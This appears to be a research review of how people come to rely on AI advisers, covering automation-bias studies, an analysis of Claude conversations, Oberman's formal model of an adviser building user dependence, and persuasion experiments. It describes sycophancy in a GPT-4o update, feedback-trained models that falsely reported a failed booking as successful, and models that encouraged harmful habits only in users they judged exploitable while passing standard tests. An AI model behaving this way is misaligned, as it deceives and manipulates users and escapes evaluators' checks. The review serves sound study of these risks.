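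Delegating to the model could have been sensible even though its advice was so bad, contrary to what the researchers argue. Participants had little way of knowing that this model was very bad at film details, and someone whose assistant is usually right has some reason to trust it about the colour of a cartoon turtle. The disappearance of "I don't know" is still worrying, because feeling sure can stop people from seeking more information. A loan officer who admits that she can't tell whether an applicant is a good risk will ask for another pay slip, but she won't ask if a recommendation on the screen makes her feel sure.

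### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

People might still learn from experience which advisers to ignore. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who discussed five questions, mostly about science and probability, with an AI adviser. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers told the adviser which one to argue for. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it argued against the student's first answer. Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

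The table gives the share of students who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question. For the first two rows, the researchers chose a question the student was unsure about. For the other two, they chose one the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence.

| Student's first answer | Feedback | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
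| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The adviser always disagreed on the fifth question, so these figures measure how often students changed their minds, just as the loan officer gave up her own view in 15 of 20 cases. Without feedback, the adviser's record had no reliable effect on how often students switched. Students who got feedback learned from the record, but 61% of the unsure ones still switched after seeing the adviser get four questions in a row wrong.

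Feedback also had a drawback. Two thirds of the students who had seen the adviser succeed four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the adviser disagreed. An adviser that is nearly always right can therefore mislead people badly when it is wrong, and feedback on its past answers won't prevent this. On many everyday questions, people get no feedback anyway. Someone who takes an assistant's advice on a career or a quarrel may never find out whether other advice would have been better.

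### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Before chatbots existed, aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if she prescribes a drug on the system's advice although the patient's file warns against it, and an error of omission if she misses a dangerous drug interaction because no alert appeared.

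AI advice can have a large effect on professionals' judgments. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high, so these numbers don't carry over directly to a hospital.

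Training does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Those doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. If they did as well as the others on the three cases without errors, the planted errors lowered their accuracy on the remaining three by almost 30 percentage points.

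Doctors don't always adopt an AI's assessments. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessments and the notes of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but, like the trial of risk scores for judges, it doesn't show how often they followed the advice.

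The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. As Shaw and Nave recount, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks, which they called algorithm appreciation. Both findings fit Jones and colleagues' experiments with students, whose trust in the AI adviser was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors. In the last experiment, students accepted an AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, though, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would favour an AI's advice over a doctor's or an accountant's.

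Seeing an AI make a mistake is the best single predictor of whether people will avoid its advice, and people who are confident in their own answer are also less likely to defer to it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Explanations, which chatbots add to almost everything, do not reliably help people judge a recommendation and sometimes make them trust a wrong one more.

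### What people bring to Claude

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the questions. Sharma and colleagues instead analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, which show what people hand over to AI when they choose for themselves. Two of the study's four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a check against human graders, more than 95% of the model's grades came within one level of theirs. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the rates below are rough.

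The researchers looked for three kinds of disempowerment potential, one for each part of their definition. Reality distortion potential means the assistant could give someone false beliefs, such as by confirming that the government is watching them. Value judgement distortion potential means a user lets the assistant decide what is right or who is good, as when someone asks it whether a boyfriend is abusive and accepts the verdict. Action distortion potential means a user hands over actions that ought to express their own values, such as writing a breakup message.

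The most common severe kind was reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. The other two severe kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Most of the risk was in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up roughly 40% of all use.

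The potential for disempowerment is weaker than actual harm. A doctor who controls which drugs a patient can get and explains his illness to him could easily disempower him, but she does not if she acts as he would want. A transcript rarely shows what the user values, so it is hard to tell from one whether the user was disempowered. Signs that distortion had actually occurred were rarer than signs of potential, at 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users had ended relationships or sent angry messages because of beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most of them still held those beliefs. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, often immediately. These counts are probably too low, because a person who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so.

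In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The cause has not been established. Conversations about personal matters became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the rise took months. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer ratings are complaints about mistakes, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

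Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. Approval was well below average where there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, but it stayed above average where they had come to believe something false. A user who doesn't know that a belief is false has no reason to complain about it, so a company that trained its models on such ratings alone might reward disempowering answers. But on a set of test prompts, a standard model used to score candidate answers in training neither favoured nor discouraged them.

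These rates are evidence about breadth because they show which parts of life people bring to an assistant. They don't show how often people follow its advice, because nobody varied Claude's answers to see whether people's decisions changed. They also count conversations rather than people or decisions, so they can't show what share of anyone's choices Claude affected.

### Why people keep asking

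People can like an adviser's answers without being under its control. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. The users most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. One woman in Singapore credited it with her higher pay and new respect from male colleagues. A father used it to learn enough about autism to judge the clinicians treating his son.

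Such gains often mattered more to them than errors did. A business owner had asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting after saying several times that the work was almost done. She made the slides herself and kept using the chatbot because it had helped her leave a religious cult. Algorithm aversion would have led her to use it less. However, the study recruited daily users, so it left out anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake. Several of the researchers worked at Google, which sells a chatbot.

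The interviews record how people felt, and people can be mistaken about how much agency they have. Participants whose lives were less stable tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and to report larger gains. They may have had the most to gain or been the least able to judge the advice. Many of the 51 participants had doubts themselves. An American who used AI to analyse data caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum, and worried that he was "getting dumb".

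### Skills after the AI is gone

There is some evidence that using AI can make people worse at solving problems without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people solved a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that had been given the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout, but the way the researchers screened participants may have left weaker ones in the AI group. The second experiment, with 585 people, fixed this problem, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, but in the second that difference could easily have been due to chance.

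How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use it, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, although the groups had scored about the same on a test at the start. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar result with logic puzzles. People who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their results with AI overstated what they could do without it. An employer who sees only assisted work could likewise overestimate what staff can do on their own.

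A fifteen-minute task on fractions can't show how years of using an assistant would affect people. They might learn where it tends to fail and check it there, and so follow bad advice less often. Or they might stop practising, lose the ability to check, and follow bad advice more often. A short task also can't show whether an assistant has changed what its users want, or whether they could go back to deciding without it.

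The longer studies have produced conflicting results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a working paper that followed 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months. After the students began to use AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so those who took it up may have differed in other ways. The survey also cites an experiment that found no detectable loss of skill after AI help, and it does not present the short experiments as proof of lasting loss.

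The best-known evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that when doctors worked without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI detector and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so some other change between them may explain the drop.

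*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of a similar detector, and found no loss of skill after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 32% of examinations before using the AI, 40% with it and 36% afterwards. But they were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The six experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

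## Can an adviser that only talks come to steer its user?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what the AI recommended, and it made no difference whether people used it again. Commercial assistants are different, because companies train them partly on users' approval. If people who depend on an assistant also rate it more highly, training could favour answers that make them depend on it, and a system that can only talk might come to steer its users.

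### Making AI safe by letting it only answer questions

AI safety researchers have long considered building an AI that can only answer questions. They call such a system an "oracle" and use the term "boxing" for restricting what it can access. An oracle has no robot arms, bank account or internet connection. Even if its aims conflicted with people's, the reasoning goes, it could not carry them out, because people can ignore its answers.

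If an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, tells a factory manager to mix two chemicals and he does, it has acted through him. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an oracle gives little protection if its aims differ from its users'. An answer can also change the outcome it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money, and an oracle rewarded for accuracy could score well by making self-fulfilling forecasts.

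Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs for this problem. One is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. For example, an operator might seal a random tenth of the bank forecasts and later score only those, so that influencing readers would not increase the oracle's reward. The other can only choose from a limited list of permitted answers, which leaves little room for persuasion. Both are safe only while tasks remain episodic, with each question and its reward kept separate from the next. An assistant that someone consults daily for years, and whose training rewards answers that users have read and liked, differs greatly from both designs.

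The idea still has supporters. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would build theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, without acting as an agent. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue this approach. In August 2026 Oberman, who is affiliated with LawZero, asked whether restrictions on an oracle still protect its user if reliance grows with use.

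### Oberman's two equations

Oberman's model runs in rounds. In each round the adviser sends a message and the person acts. With probability ε (epsilon) she does what the message directs, and with probability 1 − ε she does what she would have done anyway:

x(t+1) ~ (1 − ε(t)) · T₀(x(t)) + ε(t) · D(x(t), m(t))

Here x(t) is the person's situation in round t and m(t) is the message. T₀ gives the probabilities of her next situation if she follows her own course, and D gives them if she obeys the message. The sign ~ means that the next situation is drawn at random from this mixture.

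For a choice between two options, ε equals the follow rate. The model reproduces the loan officer's approval rates, 20% after "decline" and 90% after "approve", if ε = 0.70 and she approves two thirds of the files she decides herself. She decides 30% of files herself, so she approves 0.30 × 2/3 = 20% of all files whatever the advice. She follows the advice on the other 70%, so "approve" raises her approval rate to 90%.

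If ε = 1, the person's own course has zero weight, so the adviser's message alone fixes the probabilities of what she does next, regardless of her values, knowledge or reasoning. This is full determination, and it covers every decision in the model. If ε = 0, she ignores the adviser completely.

The second equation describes how reliance changes:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Each round, a share δ (delta) of the person's reliance fades, and the adviser's message converts a share η (eta) of their remaining independence into new reliance. The value of η depends on the message, and in the case Oberman analyses it is 0 for a plain helpful answer and positive for a flattering or dependence-building one. If η is 0.01 and nothing fades, the first such message raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, but the same message adds only 0.005 once reliance has reached 0.5. If reliance also faded by 1% a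 round, repeating such messages would raise it towards 0.5, where it would level off.

### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. To calculate it, imagine that she picks a plan that doesn't use the messages, and that the adviser then sends whichever messages are worst for her. The best result she can secure on those terms, judged by her own goals, is her guarantee:

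W(x, ε) = max over her plans of [min over the adviser's messages of V]

V is the value of everything that follows, with later rounds counting for less.

In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy alternative worth 0. She might be a student choosing whether to write the next page of her thesis or put it off. Left alone, she writes every time. If the adviser always pushes her to put it off, she writes with probability 1 − ε, so her guarantee is 1 − ε per round.

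Oberman deliberately assumes the worst adviser, following Pettit's view that another's power to interfere limits freedom even when unused. An adviser that always told the student to write would leave her results unchanged, but her guarantee would still fall as ε rose, because she would be less able to resist if the advice ever changed. Oberman's overall index of loss credits a helpful adviser for the good it does, so the index can be zero for this student even when her guarantee is low.

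He proves that the guarantee never rises as reliance grows, whatever the person's goals, provided the adviser can recommend anything she might have done herself. This condition matters because an adviser that could only recommend delay, but earned approval when she wrote, would do worse the more she obeyed it. The condition is reasonable for chatbots, which can produce almost any sentence.

### When building reliance pays

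Oberman then gives the adviser a reason to build reliance by rewarding it with the user's approval in each round. He assumes that a user who already defers to the adviser second-guesses it less and so rates the same answer higher, by α × ε. He also assumes that a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful than the best answer, which lowers the user's approval by c in that round.

His main worked example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. Starting from no reliance, one dependence-building message costs 0.1 now and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much later approval counts. Let γ (gamma) be the value of approval one round from now relative to approval today. The later gains then add up to

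0.01 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.01 × γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.90 this comes to 0.09, less than the cost, so the adviser does best by simply answering. At γ = 0.95 it comes to 0.19, which exceeds the cost, so building reliance is better. The amount equals the cost at a patience threshold of about 0.909. The general formula for the threshold is γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

Each further dependence-building message gains the adviser less, because the person has less independence left to lose. At γ = 0.95, a message sent at reliance ε gains 0.19 × (1 − ε), which falls to the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending it when ε is about 0.47. Starting from zero, reliance reaches that level after 64 such messages in a row. The adviser then gives only its most useful answers, and reliance stays at that level because it doesn't fade in this example. An evaluator who saw only the messages from round 65 onward would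 find nothing wrong.

More patience leads to more reliance, as the same formulas show:

| Patience (γ) | Reliance at which building stops paying | Rounds of building from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | none built | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 459 |

A patient enough adviser can bring reliance arbitrarily close to 1, but reliance never reaches 1. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real assistant.

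The threshold exists only because building reliance lowers approval at first. If users like a flattering answer at least as much as a useful one, c is zero or negative, and training rewards flattery even when it counts only approval of the current answer. The adviser's patience then no longer matters. Whether c is positive in practice is therefore one of the most important empirical questions about the model.

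### A one-time check, a cap and a memory reset

An evaluator may correctly find before launch that people mostly ignore the adviser, so that no single message can do much, but ε changes after launch. Oberman proves that no limit calculated only from ε at launch, ignoring how patient the adviser is, can rule out a nearly total loss of the person's guarantee. Checking every message for steering doesn't help either, because a message can recommend exactly what the user was about to do anyway and still praise her for asking.

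Part of this result comes from how Oberman defines the check. It requires that no message shift behaviour by more than the current ε, which no message can do. The theorem doesn't cover other checks a developer might run, such as testing for flattery itself or measuring the follow rate every month.

A cap keeps ε below a set level whatever happens in the conversation. A bank could impose one by hiding the recommendation on a random half of the files, so that the follow rate across all files could not exceed 0.5 however much the officers trusted the system. A cap limits the gap between what a person could achieve alone from her current position and what she can still guarantee. The general limit, ε/(1 − γ)², is loose. At γ = 0.95, a cap of 0.05 gives a limit of 20, which is also the most she could ever gain. In the thesis example, the actual loss under that cap would be at most 1.

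A cap on reliance does not undo steering that has already happened. Suppose an adviser recommends every round that a widow sell her house, and a cap keeps her reliance at 0.05. If she would never sell on her own, she has a 5% chance of selling each round and a 92% chance of having sold after 50 rounds. The adviser also keeps an incentive to build reliance, since raising it to the cap can still benefit the adviser.

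A memory reset weakens the adviser's incentive to build reliance. It ends the relationship after a set number of rounds and returns reliance to its starting level, so the adviser has less time to benefit from any reliance it builds. At γ = 0.95, a dependence-building message at the start of a 15-round session gains the adviser 0.097 in later rounds, just under the 0.1 it loses by sending the message. The best strategy therefore never builds reliance in 15-round sessions. In a 16-round session the opening message gains 0.102, so it is worth sending, but no later message is, and reliance reaches just 0.01. With 30 rounds, twelve such messages would be worth sending, and reliance would reach about 0.11.

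Like a cap, a reset doesn't undo past steering, and the widow's house stays sold when the next session begins. A reset also gives little protection to someone who starts each session already trusting the adviser. This is a serious problem in practice because ε is a habit of the person, and deleting a chatbot's stored memories doesn't make its user forget that it is usually right. Oberman allows for this by letting reliance restart above zero, but his result that short sessions remove the incentive assumes that reliance restarts at zero or at a point no more favourable to the adviser. A company could target the incentive more directly by ensuring that training never rewards an answer for approval in later sessions.

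Both safeguards have drawbacks. The cap blocks good advice along with bad, and the reset erases useful memories, such as a user's allergies, along with everything else. Oberman adds that the people who maintain a cap are likely to use AI, so the cap may not stay as independent of the system's influence as assumed in the model.

### Where real users differ from the model

Oberman calls his single number for reliance a caricature. Someone may follow an assistant on tax and ignore it on marriage. Reliance may not be stable even within one subject. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that it depends more on how noticeable recent errors are and on cues in the situation than on a settled attitude of trust. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) concludes from earlier research that models of repeated AI use should allow for differences between people, which a single curve for everyone does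 not.

In the model, reliance also grows whether or not the advice is good. Earlier experiments reviewed by Jones and colleagues found that people rely more on systems they have seen to be accurate, and students in their own study did the same when they got feedback. An assistant that flattered its users and made mistakes would therefore probably lose some users it would keep in the model. Oberman leaves quality out because he wants a guarantee that holds however bad the advice is. The omission matters least when people get no feedback.

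In the model, a person either obeys a message or acts as if she had not read it, so the model does not cover the driver who used the recommended turn to plan a different route. How many people the model describes well depends on the task. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 53% of responses closely matched the AI's text when people could choose whether to ask for it, and 25% did when everyone received it. Compliance is a fairly good description of the people who gave those responses, but it leaves out many of the others.

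Oberman shows that someone who can use what the messages tell her has a guarantee at least as high as someone who can't, so on this point his model overstates the loss. There is no difference at ε = 1, where her own plans never take effect. But the guarantee assumes that she uses the messages as well as possible. A real user may believe a false message and base a bad plan of her own on it, and the model leaves out that influence.

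Two other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It keeps the person's goals fixed, so it can't represent an adviser that changes what she wants. It also keeps her unaided ability fixed, although long use may weaken it. Oberman accepts that a decline in her skill would be a further loss, which neither a cap nor a reset would limit. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), studies of repeated use have examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they can still reason without it.

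### Does training on approval produce flattery?

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree).

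Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. In Oberman's terms, flattery seems not to have reduced approval at all, at least in the short run. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. However, the update combined several changes, so it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

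In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect of ratings by training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user could not see this. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about habits such as drug use. When only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their habits, it learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

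Another language model played the users, and the researchers set up some of these simulated users to reward bad answers. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings can do to a model, but not how common they are among real users. A check at launch could miss the manipulation, because the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy. Adding safety training and using an AI judge to filter the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

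Most training on human preferences instead has raters compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, if training pressure is mild, this increases agreement with users' false beliefs when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. They tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting more strongly for high scores made the model agree with the user's wrong answer more often on those questions and less often on the others.

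Human raters do not seem to prefer agreement strongly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. In the collection with the largest gap, raters chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points even when the user's moral claim was invalid. The other two collections showed little or no such preference on invalid moral claims. This is consistent with an earlier conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement most when they rate answers to their own prompts, as users do when they give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up.

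Other work puts the origin of sycophancy earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good answers, and then trains on preferences. By the end of the second stage, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. The last stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These were small models trained on pairs of answers, so the result may not carry over to a large assistant trained on its own users' ratings.

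Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile such findings. They tested 13 versions of models from five families and found two behaviours with different origins. The models already deferred to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", before any training as assistants. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason was largely absent before that training and appeared in every version that had received it. Yang and colleagues' models often gave way under pressure without assistant training, but the users in that study went on to offer justifications and citations. Removing ratings from training would therefore not remove all flattery, because approval is only one of several sources.

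After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy before each release, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good, and offer some models to volunteers first. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the training reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing such agreement while changing the model as little as possible. But the method requires detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when the agreement is only implied.

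An adviser's memory of its user can still make it more sycophantic. In 2025 OpenAI had no evidence that storing facts about users broadly increased sycophancy, but the following year Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The AI doesn't need a long-term strategy for this to happen, so clearing the profile might reduce flattery immediately. Oberman's model doesn't include this benefit of resets.

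### From flattery to dependence

A flattering answer builds reliance only if it makes people more inclined to use or obey the assistant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that sycophancy led people to trust the models more. Users also gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude. These findings suggest that an assistant that builds reliance often loses little user approval in the short term, and may gain some.

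Evidence over longer periods is more mixed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI for three weeks or had no AI to talk to. People normally preferred to take such matters to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with a sycophantic AI than with a neutral one. The shift appeared early and then persisted, whereas Oberman's second equation suggests it would grow gradually. Three weeks may be too short to tell. The AI appealed to people mainly because they felt understood, not because it made them more certain.

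Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users, in trials with 3,534 people. Over four weeks, people's desire to keep using the relationship-seeking model diverged from how much they enjoyed it, a pattern associated with dependence, and they gained no discernible psychological or social benefit. Attachment was strongest to the moderate version, so a company that maximised this behaviour might put users off. Wanting to talk to an assistant is also different from following its recommendations, which is all that ε counts. A lonely man might chat with one every night and never take its advice about money.

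## Can AI shape what people believe and want before they choose?

An AI can influence a person's decision even if they don't consult it when they decide. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about rent control in March, and its answer leaves her slightly more in favour. In November she votes on a rent control measure without consulting any AI. Nobody could measure her follow rate for that vote, because there was no recommendation to switch. Yet a different answer in March might have changed her vote by changing the views she brought to it.

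Her rent and her quarrels with her landlord also affect her vote, so the March answer is unlikely to determine it. But she can't remove the answer's influence by ignoring AI on the day she votes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified tissue images in a simulated diagnosis with help from a biased system, and later made the same type of error as the system when they worked alone.

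### Persuasion in conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. People rated their agreement with a political statement on one of 707 issues from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants' ratings moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's side on the 100-point scale than those of people who had no such conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the original shift.

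Bigger models were more persuasive, but how a company trained its model could matter more than size. One version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier version that was probably the same size. That difference is slightly larger than the gain the researchers predicted from 100 times as much computing power. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. Picking replies this way raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

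Models were most persuasive when they used facts, or at least claims that sounded like facts. Models told to supply evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The evidence instruction raised the number of checkable claims the newer GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

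Someone who changes her mind because of good evidence keeps her autonomy. But someone who hears 25 claims in nine minutes, nine or ten of them inaccurate, can't check them as she listens, and she may remember the conclusion longer than the claims.

AI's advantage over people in persuasion seems to depend on how much it can write. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing AI and human messages and found practically no difference on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters in live text chats. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and the AI's 294. When the researchers limited the AI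 to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters, who had received coaching by then.

An AI can change what people do while barely changing their beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a short conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did.

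### Persuasion in ordinary use

These participants were all paid to talk to a persuasive AI, but outside an experiment, somebody has to get people to start the conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people had seen either. In their first experiment, more than half of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary campaign methods, but that reaching large numbers of voters would be much harder with chatbots.

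The best test of everyday use so far is a November 2026 field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their own view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

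The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion shifted it by about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

Part of the reason is that four in ten people in the hidden group never saw the subject come up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But even those who got the arguments changed their views only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about something else is a weak form of persuasion. The hidden group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers.

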